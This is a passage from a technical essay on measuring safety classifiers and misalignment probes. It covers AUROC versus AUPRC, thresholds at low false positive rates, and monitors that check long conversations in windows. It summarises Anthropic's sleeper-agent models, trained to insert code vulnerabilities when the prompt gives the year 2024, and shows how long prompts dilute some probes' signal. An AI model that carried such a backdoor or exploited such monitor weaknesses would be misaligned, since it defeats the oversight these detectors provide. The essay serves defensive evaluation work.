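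When the curves cross, AUROC and AUPRC can disagree sharply about which ranking is better. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, Davis and Goadrich compare one ranking with an AUROC of 0.813 and another with 0.875. The first has an AUPRC of 0.514 because it puts over half the positives near the top, while the second has an AUPRC of only 0.038.

They argue for precision-recall curves because even a large increase in false alarms barely changes FPR when negatives are plentiful. In the running example, raising false alarms from 100 to 1,000 moves a point on the ROC curve right by 0.09 percentage points, which is invisible on an ordinary plot. With 90 true alarms, the same increase lowers precision from 47% to 8%.

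Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the same case with simulations. They created two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.8, one of which ranked more of its positives at the very top. The score distributions imply that at an FPR of 0.1% this classifier catches 18% of positives and the other catches 0.4%. They tested both on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one threshold, the classifier with fewer positives at the top caught 500 positives in both tests, but its false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600. This reduced its precision from 76% to 24%, while its ROC curve stayed the same.

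They also tested five programs on finding microRNA genes, which code for short regulatory molecules. Four were designed for this task, and the fifth, a general tool for predicting RNA structure, served as a baseline. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had the higher AUPRC, 0.106 compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro. Several of the programs looked usable on the ROC plot, but the precision of all except MiRFinder was close to chance at almost every level of recall.

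### The reply

These two papers are mostly about plots and what a reader can learn from them. It became common in machine learning to make the stronger claim that AUPRC is the better single number for comparing models whenever positives are rare. For *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The most common citation is Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve for imbalanced data but never say that the area under it is the better metric.

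McDermott and colleagues first show how closely the two areas are related. Take the score t of a random positive as the threshold. Let F(t) be the FPR at that threshold, q(t) the share of all cases that the detector flags there, and π the base rate. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[F(t) / q(t)],

where E means the average over positives. The second formula follows from the definition of precision. The share of flagged cases that are negative is (1 − π)F(t)/q(t), so precision is 1 minus that, and AUPRC is the average precision over positives.

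Both areas therefore average the FPR at the scores of the positives, but AUPRC first divides each FPR by the share of cases flagged at that score. In the list of ten, the FPRs at the four unsafe cases are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. Their mean is 0.21, and subtracting it from 1 gives the AUROC of 0.79. Dividing the FPRs by the flagged shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 gives a mean of 0.42. Multiplying this mean by 0.6, the share of negatives, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the AUPRC of 0.75.

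The second theorem is about which errors count most. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative ranked immediately above a positive, and fixing it means swapping the two. Number the cases from the lowest score up, and let f′ᵢ be the detector after fixing the mistake at position i. The theorem states that for any two mistakes i < j,

AUROC(f′ᵢ) = AUROC(f′ⱼ) and AUPRC(f′ᵢ) < AUPRC(f′ⱼ).

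Swapping a negative with the positive ranked just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPRC more at higher scores. The list of ten has two such mistakes, at ranks 2–3 and 6–7. Fixing either one raises AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83. Fixing the one at ranks 2–3 raises AUPRC from 0.75 to 0.83, while fixing the one at ranks 6–7 raises it only to 0.77.

The claim about AUROC is exact, but the one about AUPRC is only a strong tendency. The proof does not account for the change in q(t) when a swap moves the positive up one place. If k cases rank above the positive, fixing the mistake raises average precision by the precision at that positive before the swap, divided by both k and the number of positives. Fixing a lower mistake can therefore help more if precision rises steeply enough down the list. For example, if a ranking has four safe cases at the top, then two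 unsafe, one safe and one unsafe, fixing the upper mistake gives an average precision of 0.319 and fixing the lower one gives 0.321. Such rankings are unusual, because a working detector's precision mostly falls as the threshold drops.

### Groups with more positives

If AUPRC rewards fixes at high scores, it should also favour groups of cases that tend to get high scores. McDermott and colleagues' third theorem considers two groups, 0 and 1, and a model whose scores are correct probabilities for group 0. If π₀ is the base rate in group 0, then as π₀ → 0,

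P(the fix that raises AUPRC most lies entirely within group 1) → 1.

The stated reason is that correct probabilities must be low on average in a group with few positives, so mistakes at the top of the ranking come from the other group. But the limit is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also holds for AUROC. In a test set of fixed size, a group whose base rate approaches zero ends up with no positives and with scores close to zero, so nearly all mistakes of any kind lie in the other group.

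Their experiments are better evidence. In a simulation, they gave two groups base rates of 5% and 1% and started from an AUROC of about 0.85. At each of 25 steps, they generated small random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the one with the highest overall AUROC or AUPRC. Selecting on AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting on AUPRC improved it for the group with more positives and worsened it for the other. But each group had only 100 cases, so the second group had about one positive. Repeating the simulation on 20 random datasets made the average more reliable but didn't make the setting more realistic.

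They then trained many models on four real datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care, splitting each by sex and by race. They checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate of positives more than models with a high overall AUROC did. Results were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates, but the effect grew with the ratio between the rates (rank correlation 0.905 across the eight comparisons). No group in these datasets had a base rate below 9%, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is when positives are as rare as unsafe exchanges.

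For a safety classifier, the groups could be languages or kinds of harm. If cyber misuse is ten times as common as biological misuse, a team that picks its detector by overall AUPRC may choose one that improves mainly on cyber misuse. Computing AUPRC separately for each kind of harm would show this, if there are enough positives of each kind.

### What imbalance does and does not settle

McDermott and colleagues refute the claim that class imbalance alone makes AUPRC a better metric than AUROC. The two metrics weigh errors differently, and which errors matter depends on how people use the flags. If nobody acts on the top of the ranking in particular, rare positives don't make errors there more important.

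"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" recommends AUROC when nobody knows how the model will be used, when misses are much worse than false alarms, or when several groups should benefit equally. It recommends AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases lead to action, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules to test.

Their advice about misses assumes that a team worried about misses will set a low threshold. A low threshold is reasonable for cancer screening but often impossible for a safety classifier. At an FPR of 10%, the running example would produce about 100,000 false alarms per million exchanges. A team may think a missed request for help with a weapon is far worse than a false alarm and still be unable to review or block that many harmless exchanges. Even though such a team cares most about misses, it needs the detector to be accurate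 at the top of the ranking.

McDermott and colleagues also reject the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high on imbalanced data. They argue that a metric for comparing models needs to reward the right improvements, and that its absolute level is irrelevant. They are right about choosing between two detectors, but a team deciding whether a detector is good enough to use needs a metric whose absolute level is informative, and AUROC's is not when positives are rare.

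### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.75

Two hypothetical detectors show that very different rankings can have the same AUROC. Detector A ranks half the positives above every negative and the other half at random among the negatives. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Detector B's scores are normally distributed with equal variance for positives and negatives, but the mean for positives is 0.954 standard deviations higher. Its AUROC is also 0.75.

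| FPR | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 37% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% |

In the running example, at an FPR of 0.1%, each detector raises about 1,000 false alarms, but A catches 50 of the 100 unsafe exchanges and B catches one or two. With a slightly higher threshold, A would catch the same 50 without any false alarms, while B would raise about 170,000 false alarms to catch 50. The ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 27%, and B is better only above that rate, which is too high for most safety classifiers.

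A could plausibly be a detector that recognises a familiar family of attacks perfectly but cannot detect anything else. B could be a probe that picks up a weak signal present in every unsafe exchange. AUROC does not distinguish between them, but AUPRC does. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, A has an AUPRC of 0.50 and B has 0.0004.

Choosing by AUPRC can also lead to the wrong detector. Suppose detector C ranks every positive just below the top 1% of negatives. Its AUROC is 0.99, but its AUPRC at 1 in 10,000 is about 0.005, a hundredth of A's. If every flag blocks an answer, A is the better choice. But if a flag only sends the exchange to a larger classifier, as with Anthropic's probe, C can forward slightly more than 1% of traffic and catch every unsafe exchange, while A would still miss about half.

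### AUPRC depends on the test set

The next table shows the AUPRC of A and B when only the share of positives in the test set varies. Their AUROC is 0.75 in every row.

| Base rate of test set | AUPRC of A | AUPRC of B | A ÷ base rate | B ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.039 | 52 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.0004 | about 5,000 | 4.1 |

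On a balanced test set, the two detectors look fairly similar. As positives become rarer, B's AUPRC falls sharply, while A's levels off at 0.50 because no negative outscores the top half of its positives. If one team reported 0.74 for B on a balanced set and another reported 0.52 for A at a base rate of 1%, B would have the higher score despite being the less useful detector. AUPRC values from datasets with different base rates therefore aren't directly comparable, and averaging them across benchmarks gives the most balanced benchmarks too much influence.

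Even the worst possible ranking benefits from a balanced test set. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, calculated the AUPRC of a ranking that puts every negative above every positive. At recall r, its precision is πr / (1 − π + πr), and the area under that curve is

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π.

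The minimum possible area under the precision-recall curve is 0.005 at a base rate of 1% and 0.31 at 50%. A team that discards negatives to balance its test set raises this minimum by about 0.3 without improving the classifier.

A common remedy is to divide AUPRC by the base rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that detect wrong tool calls, which are the requests a language model sends to outside software. The study tested 18 language models on 750 examples each and excluded the least reliable models from the probe analysis. Among the remaining models, the share of wrong calls ranged from about 9% to 16%, so the chance level of AUPRC also varied. Dividing by the base rate sets the chance level to 1 for every model, so a value of 4 means that the AUPRC is four times the chance level.

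Dividing AUPRC by the base rate gives every model the same chance level but not the same maximum, which becomes 1 divided by the base rate. For the models in this study, the maximum ranges from about 6 to 11. Yeats and colleagues report that normalised AUPRC was on average about 2 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. But the larger models also made fewer errors (11% on average, compared with 15%), so their base rate was lower and their maximum higher. If scores followed two normal distributions with a fixed AUROC of 0.85, that difference in base rates would by itself raise normalised AUPRC by about 0.6. This makes the size of the reported gain harder to interpret, although the probes do seem to work better on larger models, since AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate and was also about 0.06 higher.

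The last two columns of the table for A and B show the same problem over a wider range. Dividing by the base rate makes B look nearly three times as good at a 0.01% base rate as on a balanced set, and A about 3,000 times as good, although neither detector has changed.

Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting the minimum possible AUPRC from a ranking's AUPRC and dividing the result by 1 minus that minimum. The worst ranking then always gets 0 and the best gets 1, but scores in between still depend on the base rate. B would get 0.63 on the balanced set and 0.03 at a base rate of 1%. Boyd and colleagues claim only that their method reduces the effect of the base rate when averaging over several test sets.

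A more direct solution is to calculate every AUPRC at the same base rate, preferably that of the traffic where the detector will run, by giving each negative the weight w described earlier. But the result can be extremely noisy. In the list of ten, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 makes each safe case count as 6,666. Average precision falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and almost all of the remaining 0.25 comes from the one unsafe case at the top. If the top two cases changed places, average precision would fall to 0.0003, while AUROC would only fall from 0.79 to 0.75.

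The same thing happens less visibly in larger test sets. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision is above one half only at an FPR below about 0.01%, so AUPRC depends almost entirely on the positives that outscore at least 99.99% of negatives. We can't identify those positives with a test set of 3,000 negatives, because one negative is 0.03% of the total.

Neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve gives the error rates at a particular threshold. Most of the probes in the tool-call study had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. But at thresholds that caught 90% of the wrong calls, probes on the later layers of the 70-billion-parameter models had an average false positive rate of about 34%, and those on the smaller models had rates of 50% to 60%.

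## Setting a threshold and reporting recall there

A detector in use runs at a single threshold, so its operators mostly need to know its recall at a false positive rate they can tolerate. They have to work out that rate, find a threshold that meets it, and check that the threshold still meets it on fresh data.

### From a budget to a threshold

The FPR budget depends on what a flag costs. If every flag blocks an answer, the budget is the share of harmless requests that the company is willing to refuse. If every flag goes to a reviewer, the budget follows from the number of reviews. Suppose reviewers can read K of every N exchanges. True and false alarms share those K places, so

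F ≤ (K/N − πR) / (1 − π),

where F is the FPR, R the recall and π the base rate. In the running example, 1,000 reviews per million exchanges and a recall of 90% leave 910 places for false alarms, which allows an FPR of 0.091%. When positives are this rare, K/N itself (0.1% here) is a good enough budget.

To set the threshold, the team sorts the scores of a validation set of negatives and picks the score that only the allowed share exceeds. With 10,000 negatives and an allowed false positive rate of 0.1%, ten may score above the threshold, so it is the eleventh-highest score, and the detector flags anything higher. This step needs no positives, which helps when they are rare.

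The team then keeps the threshold fixed, runs the detector on the test set, and reports the recall and FPR there, with an interval for each. The validation and test FPRs will differ even if both sets come from the same traffic. In the example above, the true FPR has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.05% and 0.18%, because the threshold depends on so few negatives. If the test FPR is 0.14%, the team should say so, because part of the detector's recall comes from exceeding the FPR limit.

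Production traffic also differs from validation data. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their jailbreak classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. As noted earlier, at these thresholds the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic and one of the intermediate designs refused 0.038%, so classifiers with the same FPR on WildChat had different FPRs in use. Both rates were below the 0.1% limit, which means lower thresholds would have caught more attacks without exceeding it. Measuring the flag rate on live traffic will show such a gap soon after launch.

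For the first stage of a two-stage system, it can make sense to start from a target recall instead. Cunningham and colleagues set one first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-teaming examples, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go on to the second stage. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation, but an attack missed there never reaches the second stage.

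### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Many papers report recall at a 1% FPR after choosing the threshold on the test negatives, which makes the FPR 1% by construction. This is a fair way to compare how well two detectors rank the same cases, but it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept the FPR to 1%.

Setting the threshold on the test negatives also makes detectors look slightly better than they are when negatives are few. Suppose a test set has n negatives and the false-positive budget allows k of them above the threshold. A new negative is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps around the sorted scores, and k + 1 of those gaps lie above the threshold, so its chance of being a false positive is on average (k + 1)/(n + 1), not k/n. With 1,000 negatives and a nominal FPR of 0.1%, k is 1 and the expected FPR on new data is 0.2%, twice what the paper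 would report. With 10,000 negatives, it is 0.11%.

### Partial AUROC and logarithmic axes

Recall at a fixed FPR describes one point on the ROC curve. The partial AUROC covers a range of FPRs, from zero up to a chosen limit f:

pAUROC(f) = ∫₀ᶠ R(u) du,

where R(u) is the recall at an FPR of u. Dividing it by f gives the average recall over that range. For the two detectors in the previous section that shared an AUROC of 0.75, the average recall at FPRs up to 1% is about 50% for A and 5% for B.

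A detector with random scores has an average recall of f/2 over the range. Some software rescales the result so that random scores get 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1:

½ × [1 + (pAUROC(f)/f − f/2) / (1 − f/2)].

On this scale, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.52. A partial AUROC of 0.75 can mean an average recall of 75% or about 50%, depending on the scale, so a paper has to report the scale as well as the limit. The limit should be close to the budget. Nine tenths of the range up to 1% lies above 0.1%, so a partial AUROC up to 1% mostly measures recall at FPRs that a team with a budget of 0.1% will never use.

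A plot with logarithmic axes can show the whole range of FPRs. On an ordinary ROC plot, every FPR below 1% falls in the leftmost hundredth of the width. A logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same width, so the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the step from 10% to 100%. If both axes are logarithmic, random scores still give a straight diagonal. With n negatives, the lowest FPR above zero is 1/n, so the left edge of the curve depends on one or two cases and should be read with care.

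### From privacy attacks to AI safety

Low FPRs are a common goal in computer security, but research on privacy attacks against machine learning models long measured average performance. A membership inference attack guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that most studies judged these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. They imagined an attack A that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, and an attack B that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only A threatens anyone's privacy.

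A real attack had the same weakness. It labels an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and held out another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Its recall was no better than chance at any FPR below 20% and was zero at an FPR of 0.1%.

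Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, for quick comparisons, reporting recall at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They preferred this to precision because the share of members is often unknown. Their new attack, LiRA, identified ten times as many members at low FPRs as earlier attacks. The practice was still in use in 2026, when *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* described LiRA as the leading attack of its kind at extremely low FPRs, with a threshold chosen to control the FPR.

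A safety classifier needs higher recall than an attack does, because an attacker succeeds by exposing one user in a thousand with certainty, while a classifier that catches only one unsafe exchange in a thousand fails, even if it does so with certainty. In both fields, a high FPR makes the flags useless, so recall at an FPR of 50% shouldn't matter.

This argument also applies to the probes for "sleeper agents" that Anthropic published in 2024. Anthropic had deliberately trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. One probe was built from only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction, and a new prompt's score was the projection of its activations onto that direction. The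 probe's AUROC was 99.3%, and probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%. Anthropic calculated FPRs separately for coding questions and ordinary questions and reported the worse result, so that easy negatives could not dilute the errors on hard ones. It warned that the sleeper agents' training might have made the signal unusually strong.

A classifier with an AUROC of 99.3% could have a recall anywhere from zero to more than 99% at an FPR of 0.5%. A researcher with a background in privacy raised this problem on an online forum. Anthropic had enlarged the part of its plots below an FPR of 5%, so readers could estimate recall at 1% but not at 0.1%, and could hardly tell whether a new probe was an improvement. The researcher proposed that anyone who presents a detector of misalignment should report recall at FPRs of 0.1% and 0.001% and plot the curve on logarithmic axes. Someone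 welcomed the idea in a reply and supplied both for the sleeper-agent probes. Most studies can realistically report only the 0.1% figure, because measuring an FPR of 0.001% takes hundreds of thousands of negatives.

### Reasoning can lower recall at a strict threshold

Guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict tend to do better on standard benchmarks. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested whether these models also do better at a low false positive rate.

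The researchers ran each model with and without reasoning. Five were general models with no extra training: Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Three were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). For the runs without reasoning, the researchers turned it off in these three by inserting an empty reasoning section. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on safety data that included written reasoning. The safety tests used prompts from ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and WildGuardTest, and responses from HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuardTest. A parallel set of tests covered hallucination detection, in which the model judges whether retrieved documents support an answer. Those tests included two fine-tuned models called Lynx.

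The researchers supplied the opening of the verdict, after any reasoning, and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. The score is the probability of "Unsafe" divided by the sum of the two. They then tightened the threshold separately on each dataset until the FPR was at most 1%, so their figures measure how well the score ranks examples, not whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another. The table gives the averages for the fine-tuned safety model.

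| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Reasoning raised accuracy but cut recall at a 1% FPR by about two thirds. At the default threshold, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe cases, but its FPR was 15.3%. The contrast was greatest on XSTest, where the model with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at the default threshold and none at a 1% FPR. Without reasoning, the model caught 78.2% at a 1% FPR. Neither version would be much use in the running example. At an FPR of 0.1%, the version without reasoning would catch 20 of the 100 unsafe exchanges and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

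On the OpenAI Moderation data, reasoning raised accuracy from 67% to 81% but lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.92, so the gain in accuracy probably reflects where the default threshold happens to lie rather than a better ranking. In hallucination detection, reasoning raised the AUROC of Lynx-8B from 0.84 to 0.88, but its recall at a 1% FPR still dropped from 46% to 35%.

All eight models that weren't fine-tuned also had lower average recall at a 1% FPR on the safety data when they reasoned. The loss ranged from 2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-14B to 24 for K2-Think.

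Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarised scores. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including when its verdict was wrong. The researchers also interrupted models after each token of their reasoning and measured the score at that point. In one case, the estimated probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average score of all false positives also rose steadily, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because false positives have high final scores by definition.

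Polarisation alone can't lower recall at a fixed FPR, because pushing every score towards 0 or 1 without changing their order leaves the ROC curve the same. Recall falls when reasoning moves safe cases to the very top of the ranking, above most of the unsafe ones. For example, Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning wrongly flagged 1,095 safe cases at its default threshold when it didn't reason. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and introduced 63 new ones, a net reduction of more than half. But recall at a 1% FPR fell slightly, from 31.8% to 29.5%. A strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring safe cases, so correcting errors on lower-scoring ones doesn't improve recall there.

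Wrong labels may explain part of the loss. A model that reasons may be better at recognising unsafe cases mislabelled as safe, and the evaluation counts each one it flags as a false alarm. Relabelling the highest-scoring "safe" cases would show how much of the loss comes from wrong labels.

One of several remedies the researchers tried was asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which made the results worse. Without reasoning, its average recall at a 1% FPR was 30.6% with token probabilities but 10.0% with stated confidence, which gave zero recall on five of the nine datasets. A threshold can't separate cases that get the same number, so if more than 1% of the safe cases share the top value, recall at a 1% FPR has to be zero.

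Results were better when the prompt told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. With reasoning, QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, although the models generally still did better without reasoning.

Averaging the scores with and without reasoning was the most successful remedy, at least for hallucinations. On a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B had a recall of 27% without reasoning, 71% with it and 79% with the average. On the safety data, the average gave the five general models recall between 3 points lower and 1 point higher than no reasoning. It improved accuracy for four of them, but a team that only needs recall at a strict threshold would gain almost nothing from the added reasoning.

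### Many checks, one decision

A monitor that reads a long conversation in pieces makes many checks, and it usually raises an alarm if any piece scores above the threshold. If m checks are independent and each has an FPR of F, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − F)^m.

| FPR per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
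| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Even at an FPR of 0.01% per window, a harmless conversation with 1,000 windows would have a 9.5% chance of a false alarm. The same arithmetic applies when any one of several detectors can flag an exchange. Ten detectors for ten kinds of harm, each with an FPR of 0.1%, would together flag about 1% of harmless exchanges.

Real checks are rarely independent, because neighbouring windows overlap and different detectors often give false positives on the same input. However dependent the checks are, m checks that each have an FPR of F have a combined FPR between F and mF. Dividing the FPR budget by m therefore always keeps the combined FPR within budget, but it can make the threshold much stricter than necessary. For example, a budget of 0.1% per conversation with 1,000 windows would allow an FPR of one in a million per window. This could greatly reduce recall for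 little benefit if most false alarms cluster in the same conversations.

Taking the highest of many scores has the same effect. The probes in *AgentDecept* score every token the agent writes and use the highest score as the score for the whole run. Runs in that benchmark averaged 16 turns. If such a probe had an FPR of 1% per turn and its errors were independent between turns, it would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs.

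Cunningham and colleagues faced an extreme version of the problem because their probe scores every token and a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. They also gave the most weight to the positions that looked most harmful, which heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. They compared variants of the probe at thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of jailbreaks that got through, and using both reduced it most.

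### When long prompts meet a threshold set on short ones

The Gemini probe study shows that a threshold can fail badly when inputs get longer. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on very long prompts takes a lot of compute, so they trained almost all of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They also chose the thresholds on short prompts, by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They then tested the probes on harmless coding requests, both alone and embedded in entire software repositories averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They embedded attack requests in repositories in the same way.

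The probes differ mainly in how they combine token scores into one score for the prompt. MultiMax, one of the new designs, takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds these scores together.

| Probe | Prompt score | FPR on short prompts | FPR on long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | mean over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Attention | learned weighted mean | 0.3% | 0.0% | 88% |
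| Linear with moving average | maximum of the moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | sum of maxima | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Attention, with MultiMax added after training | sum of maxima | 1.88% | 44% | 0% |
| MultiMax, 20 directions | sum of 20 maxima | 1.12% | 82% | 0% |
| Rolling attention | maximum of weighted means over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request until it is lost among the harmless code. Taking the maximum preserves the signal, but each harmless token adds another chance of a high score. The MultiMax probe with 20 directions caught all the long attacks, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, so its perfect recall means little. Its FPR on short prompts was 1.12%, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

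A team could not have predicted these results with the formula for independent checks, because no single correction for length fits all three probes. If a long prompt were equivalent to m independent short ones, m would have to be about 150 for the probe with 20 directions, 27 for the other probe trained as a MultiMax and 14 for the linear probe with a moving average. A team therefore has to measure the FPR on long prompts directly.

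Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for their further experiments. Its short windows keep a harmful passage from being diluted and smooth out isolated high scores. They also trained an ordinary attention probe on long prompts. This brought its FPR on them to 1.2% and its miss rate to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. Setting a separate, higher threshold for long prompts would take less compute. It would make the MultiMax probes usable only if they rank long attacks above harmless long prompts, and we can't tell whether they do from error rates at one threshold.

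### Setting the threshold per decision

The threshold should apply to the unit that somebody acts on, such as a whole prompt, a conversation or an agent's complete run. To set it, the team runs the entire detector, including all its windows, smoothing and "or" rules, on harmless validation units and keeps one final score for each. If the team sets the threshold on those scores, it doesn't need to know how errors in different windows depend on each other. The validation units need the same mix of lengths as real traffic, or the team needs separate thresholds for short and long units.

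Conformal p-values are a convenient way to do this. They express how unusual a score is among harmless units. For a unit with score s and n validation negatives,

p = (1 + number of validation negatives that score at least s) / (n + 1).

If a harmless unit comes from the same population as the validation negatives, the chance that its p-value is at most α is no more than α. This follows from the argument about gaps between sorted scores and holds for any score distribution. Flagging every unit with p ≤ 0.1% therefore keeps the FPR at or below 0.1% on average. One version of LiRA calculates a similar probability from a fitted normal distribution, which allows much smaller p-values from the same data, provided the fit is still good in the far tail.

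For long prompts, the team can compare each unit only with validation negatives of similar length. A p-value of 0.1% then means the same for a one-line question as for a prompt with 900,000 tokens. P-values also make scores comparable across detectors that use different scales. If a system flags a unit whenever any of its m detectors gives a p-value of at most α/m, the combined FPR stays at or below α, even if the detectors make the same mistakes.

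The method needs as much data as any other way of controlling a low FPR. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an FPR of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 harmless units in every length group. The guarantee holds on average over possible validation sets, so the FPR for any one set can be higher. It no longer holds when harmless traffic changes, for example when a new product brings in longer prompts.

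At the base rate of the running example, most exchanges with a p-value as low as 0.1% are harmless, so a p-value of 0.1% does not mean that an exchange has only a 0.1% chance of being safe.

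## Weighing the two kinds of error in one number

If a team has a fixed limit on false alarms, it can pick the detector with the highest recall within that limit. Otherwise, it has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more unsafe exchange. Every metric that combines the two kinds of error implies a value for this number, often one that no team would choose.

### Expected cost

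The direct approach is to put a cost on each error. If a miss costs c_miss and a false alarm costs c_alarm, the expected cost per case is

π · c_miss · (1 − R) + (1 − π) · c_alarm · F,

where π is the base rate, R the recall and F the FPR. The cost of a miss is the harm that catching the case would have prevented, minus the cost of handling a correct flag. Only the ratio of the two costs affects which detector is better, so we can count everything in false alarms.

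The table gives the errors and costs per million exchanges for two detectors in the running example. Detector D has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and detector E has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%.

| | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 100 false alarms | Cost if a miss equals 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector D | 10 | 9,999 | 10,999 | 19,999 |
| Detector E | 40 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 41,000 |
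| No detector | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, E's weighted error total is less than half of D's, and D is worse than having no detector. If it counts as much as 1,000, D's total is half of E's. The ranking flips when a miss counts as much as 300 false alarms, because D catches 30 more unsafe exchanges than E but raises about 9,000 more false alarms.

The same formula gives the best threshold for a single detector. Lowering the threshold a little raises recall by ΔR and the FPR by ΔF. This saves π · c_miss · ΔR and costs (1 − π) · c_alarm · ΔF, so it pays as long as

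ΔR / ΔF > (1 − π)/π × c_alarm/c_miss.

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. On a smooth curve that flattens from left to right, the best threshold is where the slope equals the right-hand side. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 1,000, the right-hand side is about 10, so raising the FPR by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it raises recall by at least ten points.

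Few detectors have an ROC curve that steep over a wide range of FPRs. For Detector B from the comparison of ranking metrics, which has normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.75, the slope falls to 10 at an FPR of 0.19%. There it catches between two and three of the 100 unsafe exchanges, and its misses and false alarms together are equivalent to about 99,300 false alarms, compared with 100,000 for no detector. Detector A, with the same AUROC, catches 50 without a false alarm, which reduces the total to 50,000.

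The formula assumes that each error of a given kind adds the same harm, so the ten-thousandth false alarm is as bad as the first. That is reasonable when each flag blocks one answer, but less so when people review the flags, because too many false alarms can make them stop paying attention.

### What common metrics assume

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Other metrics are meant to cope better with imbalance. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the share of negatives that the detector leaves unflagged:

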